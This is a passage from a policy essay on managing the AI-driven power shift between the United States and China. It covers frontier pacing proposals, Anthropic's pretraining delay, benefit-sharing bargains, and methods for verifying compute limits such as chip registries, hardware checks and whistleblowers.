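Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks equal access could mildly discourage rival armed forces from attacking each other, as long as their abilities are roughly equal. If each can break into the other's systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. When something fails, commanders may not know whether the enemy or a fault on their own side caused it.

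His main worry is about individuals. If only one person in 100 million wanted to release a deadly pathogen, there would be about 80 such people in the world, and open release would give all of them the same help that a government laboratory gets. States have reasons not to use such weapons, including the threat of retaliation and the risk to their own populations. Small groups have so far struggled to make and deliver biological weapons on a large scale, but a pathogen that spread by itself would reduce that obstacle. Experts still disagree about whether AI could design one.

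One company can publish its model without its competitors' permission, but a rule of simultaneous release would need every leading developer's agreement, because a company that kept a better model for itself would still be ahead. Even a company that followed the rule would have some time alone with its model before publication, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. And nobody can take back a published model if it turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected.

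The United States and China might more easily agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. Fearon thinks they could have a common interest in this, as Washington and Moscow did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Root also finds that shared dangers could make cooperation possible in a race that otherwise tends towards mutual sabotage. But limiting access would leave the leading states with capabilities that others lack.

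### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-part plan two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could start the first part alone. The second needs its competitors' cooperation, and some of it needs government support because of legal obstacles. The third needs the cooperation of the Chinese government.

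Amodei mainly worried that developers might lose control of their systems, and he wanted to gain time without giving up the American lead. A plan like this could slow a power shift, but it is not meant to shrink it.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

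The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Its researcher Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated the effect of such waits if developers kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

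| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They say a wait has little effect because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

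### Would a pause hand over the lead?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite complaint, arguing that Anthropic is slowing down too much and that this would give China the lead. On the available numbers, China is five to nine months behind, so the six-week delay could hardly do that. Even a 126-day delay would leave the United States about one to five months ahead if it didn't slow Chinese developers. It probably would slow them somewhat, to the extent that they learn from American models.

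Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This may reassure Americans, but it makes the plan less reassuring to Beijing. If Washington tightened chip controls whenever its own companies slowed down, China would expect to be just as far behind as before.

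Delaying a whole shift in power also doesn't make it more gradual. In the bargaining model, a single large fall in a state's relative power can make war necessary before the fall happens, and postponing it would only postpone the decision to fight. Waiting between generations of models helps more because it puts time between the steps, although a few months is short compared with the years over which a rising state might have to compensate its rival.

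*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a front-runner and a laggard, that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. It assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. If both states consider losing control of AI bad enough, both pause. If they consider it less bad, the front-runner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, which is roughly what Leavy fears. A smaller prize for winning makes it easier to sustain a pause on both sides.

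A narrower American lead would give China less reason to attack American AI projects, but it might give both countries more reason to rush. The model suggests that the temptation to cut corners on safety is greatest when the two states are almost level.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan depends on Washington being able to tell quickly whether China is using the pause to catch up.

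Restarting training after a pause could also be dangerous. If the number of chips doubles every year, developers would return from a two-year pause with four times as much compute. The first models after the pause might be a much bigger step than any before it. An agreement that paused training but let both sides keep stockpiling chips could end in a larger and faster power shift than the one it postponed.

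### Is a fast transition safer?

Sarah Kreps supports her case for a quick and open transition by pointing to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes that governments could see test results and roughly how much compute their rivals used, while code and training data stayed private. AGI might then help by simulating how a crisis would develop. Two governments that ran similar simulations might at least agree on what a blockade would lead to.

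She acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival is secretive, and that leaders who trust a flawed simulation could make a crisis worse. She also wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, whereas many people now expect it within a decade. If they are right, the uncertain period will be fairly short anyway, so there is less to gain by hurrying.

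In the bargaining model, speed helps only if it also makes the shift in power smaller, for instance because both countries reach AGI at nearly the same time. Kreps's argument therefore depends on how close together the two countries reach AGI, as well as on how much each can see.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks haste itself is the danger. In the same collection, he points out that companies used to hold back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testing often lasted only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons and defences react to each other so quickly that serious fighting starts before people can intervene.

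He doubts that governments will have time to adapt. The Cold War became more stable only after years of talks and work on ideas such as mutual assured destruction, whereas an AI lead can change within weeks or months. He wants countries to agree on minimum safety and security standards, check compliance, and reward those that take part. This requires the United States and China to cooperate, which he admits is difficult in the current climate. If only one of them accepted the standards, it would bear the burden of meeting them while the other moved ahead.

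Kreps and Brundage both want rivals to know more about each other's progress. But Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and others suggesting that developers may spend less on safety if they know too much about a rival's progress. A team that learns it is a month behind may skip a month of testing. Openness is less safe when it shows that the race is close than when it shows a country that its rival is further from success than it had feared.

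Mazarr expects gradual and uneven gains, and thinks this debate gives too much weight to a single moment of arrival. Even after a breakthrough, scientists would have to check an AI system's discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. In biology and strategy, too many causes interact for more intelligence to bring steady gains.

Uneven gains can make a power shift smaller. If better hacking improves America's odds of winning a war by 8 percentage points and faster weapons production improves China's by 6, the net shift is 2 points in America's favor. But if America's first big gain is in tracking submarines, an uneven advance could be worse than a broad one, because it would threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack before China had gained anything to offset it.

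A government can follow Mazarr's advice to keep investing, so as not to fall decisively behind, without any rival's agreement. This may not be enough if governments are very patient, because in the bargaining model a long series of small losses can still make war look worthwhile. Amodei's view that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 also counts against Mazarr's expectation, although faster progress in the laboratory need not mean faster change in armies and factories.

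### Sharing in exchange for restraint

The United States made its most ambitious offer to share a dangerous technology in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once a system of inspection and punishment was working.

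Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before dealing with controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto over punishments. Ten members of the commission supported the American plan that December, but the Soviets and Poland abstained, and the plan failed.

Each side wanted the other to take the bigger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs and could change its mind. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Smaller steps might have reduced the risk, but neither side could take back secrets once revealed. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme, so a better order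 of steps might not have saved the plan.

An AI agreement would face the same problem if Washington had to hand over a model before China opened its data centres, or the other way round. Access to a model that runs on American computers is easier to offer in stages because the United States could withdraw it, but that would also make the access worth less to China.

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest exchange in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953. The United States and other countries then supplied reactors, fuel and training to states that promised to use them peacefully, and in 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. Many countries gained research and medical facilities, which the agency could inspect in some cases. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. The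 programme depended on states being able to keep peaceful and military uses apart. This is harder with AI, because the same model can do both kinds of work.

### Paying a rival not to build

Some exchanges need less trust. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models a state that can pay to build weapons and a rival that can offer concessions to stop it. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a summary of Spaniel's work, explains that a state may choose not to build because it fears a preventive war or because weapons cost too much. If neither is enough, concessions can still persuade it. According to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), such deals may be one reason only nine states have nuclear weapons, when President Kennedy had predicted as many as 25 by the 1970s.

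The strait can illustrate how such a deal works. Suppose a state gets 35% of the tolls each year, but would get 65% from next year if it built new weapons. Building them costs as much as one year's tolls, the discount factor is 0.9, and the rival cannot credibly threaten war. The rival offers 54% every year for as long as the state stays unarmed, which is worth 5.4 years' tolls to the state. If the state took the first payment and then built the weapons, it would get only 5.39, so it keeps the deal. The rival gets 4.6, compared with 3.8 if there were no deal and the state built. The rival has no reason to stop paying, because the state could still build.

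If building cost less than about 27% of a year's tolls, however, a fixed yearly payment large enough to prevent it would leave the rival worse off than letting it happen. This is a serious difficulty for AI because, while nuclear weapons cost a government money, advanced AI may earn its developers a great deal. China would therefore want compensation for lost business as well as lost security.

Spaniel's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (CISAC, 2016), the abstract of a talk, identifies another way a deal can fail. A state may build weapons now if it expects to lose the ability to build them later, since its rival would then have no reason to keep making concessions. Chip controls could give China a similar reason to hurry. If Beijing expected the controls to block its route to advanced AI, it would also expect the United States to offer less.

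### Sharing the benefits of AI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show why sharing could also slow a race. In their model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both face more risk. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. If both are careful, a country that switches to accelerating raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Because first place is worth 80 more than second, that 30-point increase is worth 24. If the added risk lowers the expected value for each country by 15, both accelerate.

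If the winner gives 20 to the loser, the prizes become 80 and 40. Accelerating then gains a country only 12, less than the cost of 15. If each expects the other to be careful, both can stay careful. They may still accelerate if they distrust each other. The winner would also have to keep its promise to share after it had won. The model also assumes the two countries are equally placed, which they are not.

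Abraham and colleagues describe proposals for an international consortium whose members would have real-time access to the most advanced models. Karl Mueller suggests joint development between American and Chinese companies. He thinks even a group of countries without China might reassure Beijing a little, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would restrain Washington. But he warns that sharing technology makes a rival less suspicious but also more capable of attacking. In his view, rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well.

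Brundage would offer cooperative countries early access to commercial benefits and preferential access to some research. He would also give them access to the best chips if they met agreed standards, possibly using chips that the supplier could switch off remotely. This would make sharing easier to reverse. But a country might refuse the offer, because if it relied on such chips and let its own industry decline, it would lose the ability to build its own, which was the reason others were willing to compensate it.

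The goal of sharing could also be only to preserve the existing balance. If the two states with forces of 60 and 40 want to keep those odds, and AI adds 30 to the stronger state, the stronger state must help the weaker one gain 20. But nobody can measure AI's contribution to an army so precisely. The two governments would also have to accept the present balance as fair, which is unlikely if they already disagree about Taiwan.

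### Defence first

The least demanding kind of sharing would give everyone vaccines, software repairs and ways to detect attacks before anyone received the matching offensive tools. Anthropic tried a limited version of this when it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to repair their software.

Brundage expects an intermediate period in which only the most capable models give much help to someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Good rules could prolong this period while societies improve their protection. Before publishing an open model, a developer would assess how much danger it added to what people could already do. For a closed model, independent testers would have to find that extracting a dangerous capability from it cost more than creating that capability another way. For example, a model would fail if extracting the capability cost $50,000 and specialists could create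 it for $5 million.

This approach works only if protection can spread faster than the means of attack. A software patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If users take 30 days to install the patch and attackers need five days to learn how to exploit the flaw, users who haven't installed it are exposed for up to 25 days. Fearon expects AGI to improve both attack and defence in cyberspace, but cannot tell which would improve more if several states had it.

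Some defences threaten other states even when everyone receives them at once. Suppose the United States and a smaller nuclear power both receive a shield that stops 95% of incoming warheads. If the smaller power has 200 warheads and a first strike destroys 90% of them, 20 remain and only one would get through the shield. A state with 2,000 warheads could still land ten after an equally effective strike. The smaller power would therefore lose most of its deterrent.

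Promises to share such a shield are also hard to believe. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies.

Better security for dangerous systems is easier to share than the capability itself. Brundage thinks that, apart from a few special cases, the United States and China would each rather the other had secure control of its nuclear weapons. He suggests a similar minimum standard of security for the world's five to ten most capable AI projects, since neither country wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the models. A government could publish a secure chip design even if it expected its rival to break every other promise, because the design would make it harder for third parties to steal the rival's models. The design would also make the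 rival harder to spy on, which some intelligence agencies would find unacceptable.

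## Can rivals verify each other's AI capability without exposing their secrets?

Governments already spy on each other's AI programmes, but spies miss things, and a government that relies on them alone will struggle to trust a rival's promises. Pauses, limits on training and payments for not building all work better when governments can verify that every party is following the agreed rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that a trusted verification system could be among the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. But inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it or copy its best models.

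### When openness helps an attacker

Arming presents the same puzzle as war, because two states that arm against each other could often reach the same result by agreement and save the money. Debs and Monteiro traced preventive war to build-ups that rivals cannot see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, extend this work by asking why a state with nothing to hide doesn't let its rival inspect it.

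They argue that an agreement must be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, and secure enough that the inspecting side gains no great military advantage from what it sees. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

A made-up example shows how the requirements can conflict. A state has promised not to build a new weapon. A secret programme would cost it 1 a year and have a 20% chance of success each year. Success would leave the state 12 better off than if it kept the agreement, but if its rival detected the unfinished programme, the state would lose the agreement's benefits, worth 8. The state would keep its promise if the rival had at least a 22% chance of detecting the programme each year. If the programme's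 yearly chance of success were 30%, the rival would need a 46% chance of detecting it.

Without inspections, the rival has a 10% chance of detecting a violation, and the agreement is worth 45 to it while an attack is worth 40. Every 10 percentage points that inspections add to the chance of detection raise the value of an attack by 2, so the agreement is safe only until that chance reaches 35%, when the two options are worth the same. A 35% chance of detection is enough to police the slower programme but not the faster one.

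Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off explains much of Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both concealed weapons and guarded him. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed spies in the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if full inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. That conclusion is less certain than the rest of their account, because the United States might still have wanted him gone.

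The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the problem because they needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. Armies and air forces were harder to check, and Britain opposed inspections of them partly because its own stocks were low and the head of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

Careful design can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile facility at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead relied on access to a single production site and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

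The security requirement is harder to meet for AI than for missiles, because a spy who copied a finished model would need only enough chips to run it. A spy who copied missile plans would still need a factory to build the missile.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than a missile

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapon technologies to learn which ones states can limit by agreement. It focuses on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Widespread use matters because an inspector who checks one thing will also see many others.

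| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements faced few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

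Nuclear power stations and bombs can use material from the same plants, so inspectors need close access. States could accept this because a visit to a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Satellites are a harder case because a spacecraft that can dock with one to repair it can also sabotage it, and because economies and armed forces depend on satellites for many other purposes. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.

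Some scholars disagree about what makes agreement possible. The superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but did agree on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles had also become easier to distinguish from civilian space rockets, because the superpowers had moved their missiles into underground silos while the space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Governments can therefore try to improve how they observe each other's weapons or make their own easier to recognise.

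In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the worst category, which they call the "dead zone". An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would need to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would reveal secrets from across a country's armed forces and economy.

This argument is strongest against a ban on military AI, which would require inspectors to tell military software from civilian software. A limit on all very large training runs is easier to check because it applies whether a model is meant for shopping or for war planning. But it requires both countries to give up commercial benefits as well as military ones.

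### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe would rather keep military AI recognisable than limit it. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies to set common standards for AI in weapons. Members might embed cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and require the systems to explain their decisions in ways people can follow. They would audit one another and supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards.

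The closest precedent for a cartel that sets AI standards is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began to keep competition fair among companies that exported nuclear technology and later worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might similarly accept the cartel's standards in order to sell to governments.

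However, a mark identifies only systems whose owners want them recognised. A state could show its marked systems to auditors while secretly planning wars with an ordinary commercial model. Armed forces also have good reasons to use commercial models openly. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the company's existing models, not a separate military model.

Vaynman and Volpe say their cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI doesn't gain a massive advantage, nobody can keep a secret lead for long, and the rules don't expose company secrets that matter to a country's wider position. The first two conditions also make preventive war unlikely, so the cartel could help calm a moderate rivalry but would probably break down when the risk of war is greatest.

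For technologies that are hard to inspect without exposing secrets, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. Outsiders can see the effects of an attack more easily than the code behind it. But a rival can respond only after the damage, so this approach does little to reassure a state that fears a single decisive attack.

### What inspectors would need to establish

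Yonadav Shavit proposed an early and influential scheme for checking large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm how each model was trained, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

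Later work fills in this outline. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a longer report says that verifiers need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four checks. Companies and governments first declare, in confidence, what large groups of chips they own and what work these do. Inspectors must then confirm that:

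- the declared work really took place;
- it followed the rules;
- known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If three of them each have a 95% chance of catching a violation and the fourth has a 40% chance, a sensible cheat will target the fourth, and the whole system will catch the violation only about 40% of the time.

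### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample. If a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and identity numbers that are hard to fake would make it more difficult to move chips around ahead of the inspectors.

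Random checks do not help with chips that were never registered. A registry started now would have to trace the many chips already smuggled into China.

Inspectors could look for hidden data centres with satellite images, infrared cameras and records from companies that supply specialised equipment. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as useful extras, because a determined state could build underground, underwater or inside a building disguised as something else. It could also spread its training over many small sites. Each tactic involves more people and more unusual purchases, which gives investigators other leads.

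### Checking what the chips do

At a known data centre, inspectors could ask for the records of a training run, pick a few segments at random and rerun them. If the results roughly match the records, the developer probably did the work it declared. A dishonest developer might be able to fake records that pass this test, and researchers have no complete defence against this yet.

Matching results would also not rule out other work on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore estimate total computing from outside, for example with power meters, and compare it with what the developer had declared. These estimates are imprecise, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% margin of error could hide the work of 10,000.

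Devices that record traffic between the chips could give a more detailed picture. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to capture all of that traffic. Both sides would also want to take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody had built in a way to spy or sabotage the chips.

The analysis could take place on a small group of computers that the two sides guard together. The inspecting state would supply and operate the machines, while the host would control the building and everything that left it. The computers could take in a large model but release little more than a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". Human inspectors who needed to see more might volunteer to be physically isolated, an option that Baker and colleagues take from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

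Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets an inspector test a model without seeing it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

A stricter verification system would use chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Whoever issued the permissions might be able to disable a rival's data centres, which would itself be a large shift in power. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

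Checks built into AI chips could eventually be the most precise form of verification, but today's chips are not secure enough to rely on against a hostile government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Relying on people

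A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its early Gemini models. An agreement could give such employees regular private meetings with inspectors and pay them for reporting violations.

If each of 300 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 78%. Real employees are not independent, because a government would choose loyal ones and watch them closely. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs. With 30 people instead of 300, the chance would fall to 14%.

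Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent. Smaller countries could benefit too, since the United States and China each have a strong incentive to expose the other's cheating. Convincing others is harder, because showing the evidence may reveal an agency's sources.

The table summarises how far each method had got when Baker and colleagues assessed them in July 2025.

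| Method | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Inspection methods and cameras | A record of chips already sold |
| Re-running parts of a training run | The basic technique | Reliable tests for faked records |
| Power meters and other sensors | Possibly, suitable simple devices | An accurate way to turn readings into operations |
| Devices that record traffic | Partial coverage, perhaps | Hardware that can record all traffic between chips |
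| Checks built into chips | Early versions in current chips | Designs that can withstand a hostile state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable at short notice | Evidence that they work against a determined government |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Findings that other countries can easily check |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that the hardware methods could be evaded until engineers had built and tested much more. Funding has been small. Donors granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading family of devices and announced between $2 million and $10 million in 2025 for similar work.

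According to IAPS, Harack and colleagues analysed several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, which is sensible for a system that has to withstand a hostile state. In April 2026, Harack still wrote in *AI Verification* that the new tools "could" make agreements credible without exposing secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) surveys ten methods, ranging from ones that need no access to a rival's territory to ones that need a great deal, and recommends exercises in which experts try to defeat them.

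The political obstacles may be as large as the technical ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that leaders strongly want an agreement. It also notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States could keep its lead through chip controls and very good security. That outcome might suit Washington, but it could alarm Beijing.

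### Ten thousand hidden chips

An H100 chip performs roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5×10¹⁹ a day. Ten thousand of them would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and spies, inspectors and whistleblowers would have that long to notice it.

Better algorithms shorten that time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that they improve efficiency about sixfold a year. After one year at that rate, the same 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about 48 days.

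| Hidden chips | Time needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 days | 482 days | 80 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | Less than a day |

These figures assume that the hidden team has the latest methods and that its chips work together smoothly. A secret project might fall behind on both. Still, to hold capability at a fixed level, a treaty would have to lower its limit on operations about sixfold every year. After two years, inspectors would be looking for a run that 1,000 chips could finish in under three months. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working over several months, so such a run could go undetected.

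Recent models suggest that this problem already exists. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these had advanced the frontier, and a treaty that covered only larger runs would have missed them. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a foreign government relying on them could have badly misjudged how Anthropic was making progress.

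Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which inspectors cannot count. But he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding those algorithms takes many experiments. A verified limit on chips could therefore slow progress even if a limit on single training runs did not. The chip limit would also restrict how many copies of a model a country could run.

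Baker and colleagues do not expect any limit on compute to hold back a capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems so that countries can prepare defences before others catch up. If states needed more time, they could also limit chip production, which would harm ordinary business much more.

### What governments are discussing

Diplomacy has so far dealt more with principles than with inspections. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify this, and one is hard to imagine, because the evidence would lie in each country's most secret command systems.

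On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the prime minister's office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China belong to the G20.

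The independent checks could give inspectors some practice, and disclosure might prevent a few misunderstandings. But nothing on the list would limit how capable a country's AI could become, so the compact could achieve its stated aims without slowing a shift in power.

Campaigners want governments to go further. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argues that technical checks could let both countries slow automated AI research without naively trusting each other, as similar checks did for nuclear weapons. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, but most early agreements covered missiles that satellites could count, and AI research is harder to observe.

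### Better information or a binding deal?

Inspections that report on a power shift without limiting it can correct a rival's exaggerated fears, but they leave the commitment problem in place.

In the dispute over the strait, a promise to limit shipbuilding would be worthless if the rising state could build more ships in secret. But if inspectors would notice the extra ships during construction, the declining state could threaten to fight before its odds of winning fell much, so neither side would need to trust the other.

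Coe and Vaynman show that a monitored deal can work, however tempting it is to cheat, if the monitoring is good enough and does not weaken the state that allows it. If it does weaken that state, the deal also depends on the inspecting side's promise not to attack using what it learns, and nobody can enforce that promise.

The warning must also come early enough to act on. Inspectors who visited a site every 90 days would find a 290-day training run in progress but could miss a 48-day run. After an alarm, they would need time to rule out an innocent explanation, and governments would need time to agree on a response. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions and closer inspections, then demanding a temporary halt at the suspect data centre. Escalating gradually reduces the risk of punishing an innocent state, but a guilty one could use the delay to finish its training run.

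Inspectors also cannot verify what a government will want in the future. *Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes between a rival that lacks information about American intentions and one that correctly expects the United States to have reason to break its word. Information is enough to reassure the first, but the second will feel safe only if the United States would gain less by breaking its word. Verification can reduce that gain as long as both sides can punish violations. Once one side has a decisive lead, inspectors can still report that it has broken a promise, but its rivals can't do much about it.

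## Can the side that gains first bind itself not to exploit its lead?

A state that expects to gain a decisive lead could try to reassure its rivals beforehand, while they can still hold it to its word. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this. It defines restraint as a commitment not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy. The United States could keep its lead and go on competing, giving up only the chance to subjugate its rivals, in return for a lower risk that they attack first.

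The commitment would mostly bind the government, although companies develop the most advanced AI. Rivals may not see much difference between the government and those companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite.

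### Why a stronger state may outgrow its promises

A penalty that would deter a state today may not deter it later. Suppose breaking a treaty would cost a country $500 billion in lost trade. For an economy of $30 trillion, that is about 1.7% of a year's output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same loss would be less than 0.2%. The country would probably also have more to gain from breaking the treaty, because its rivals would be weaker.

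Intentions may also change, so a rival could trust the current American president completely and still decide to attack. Suppose the rival counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 20. It will hold back only while it puts the chance of being dominated at 20% or less. If the present American government has no wish to dominate anyone, but each election brings a 10% chance of one that does, the risk is 19% after two elections and 27% after three, which is above the rival's limit.

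The prospect of dominance could change what leaders want. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume the worst, because officials' past conduct doesn't show how they would behave with so much power.

### Four kinds of costly signal

The cost of a costly signal reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later. The examples in the table apply this scheme to restraint.

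| Signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
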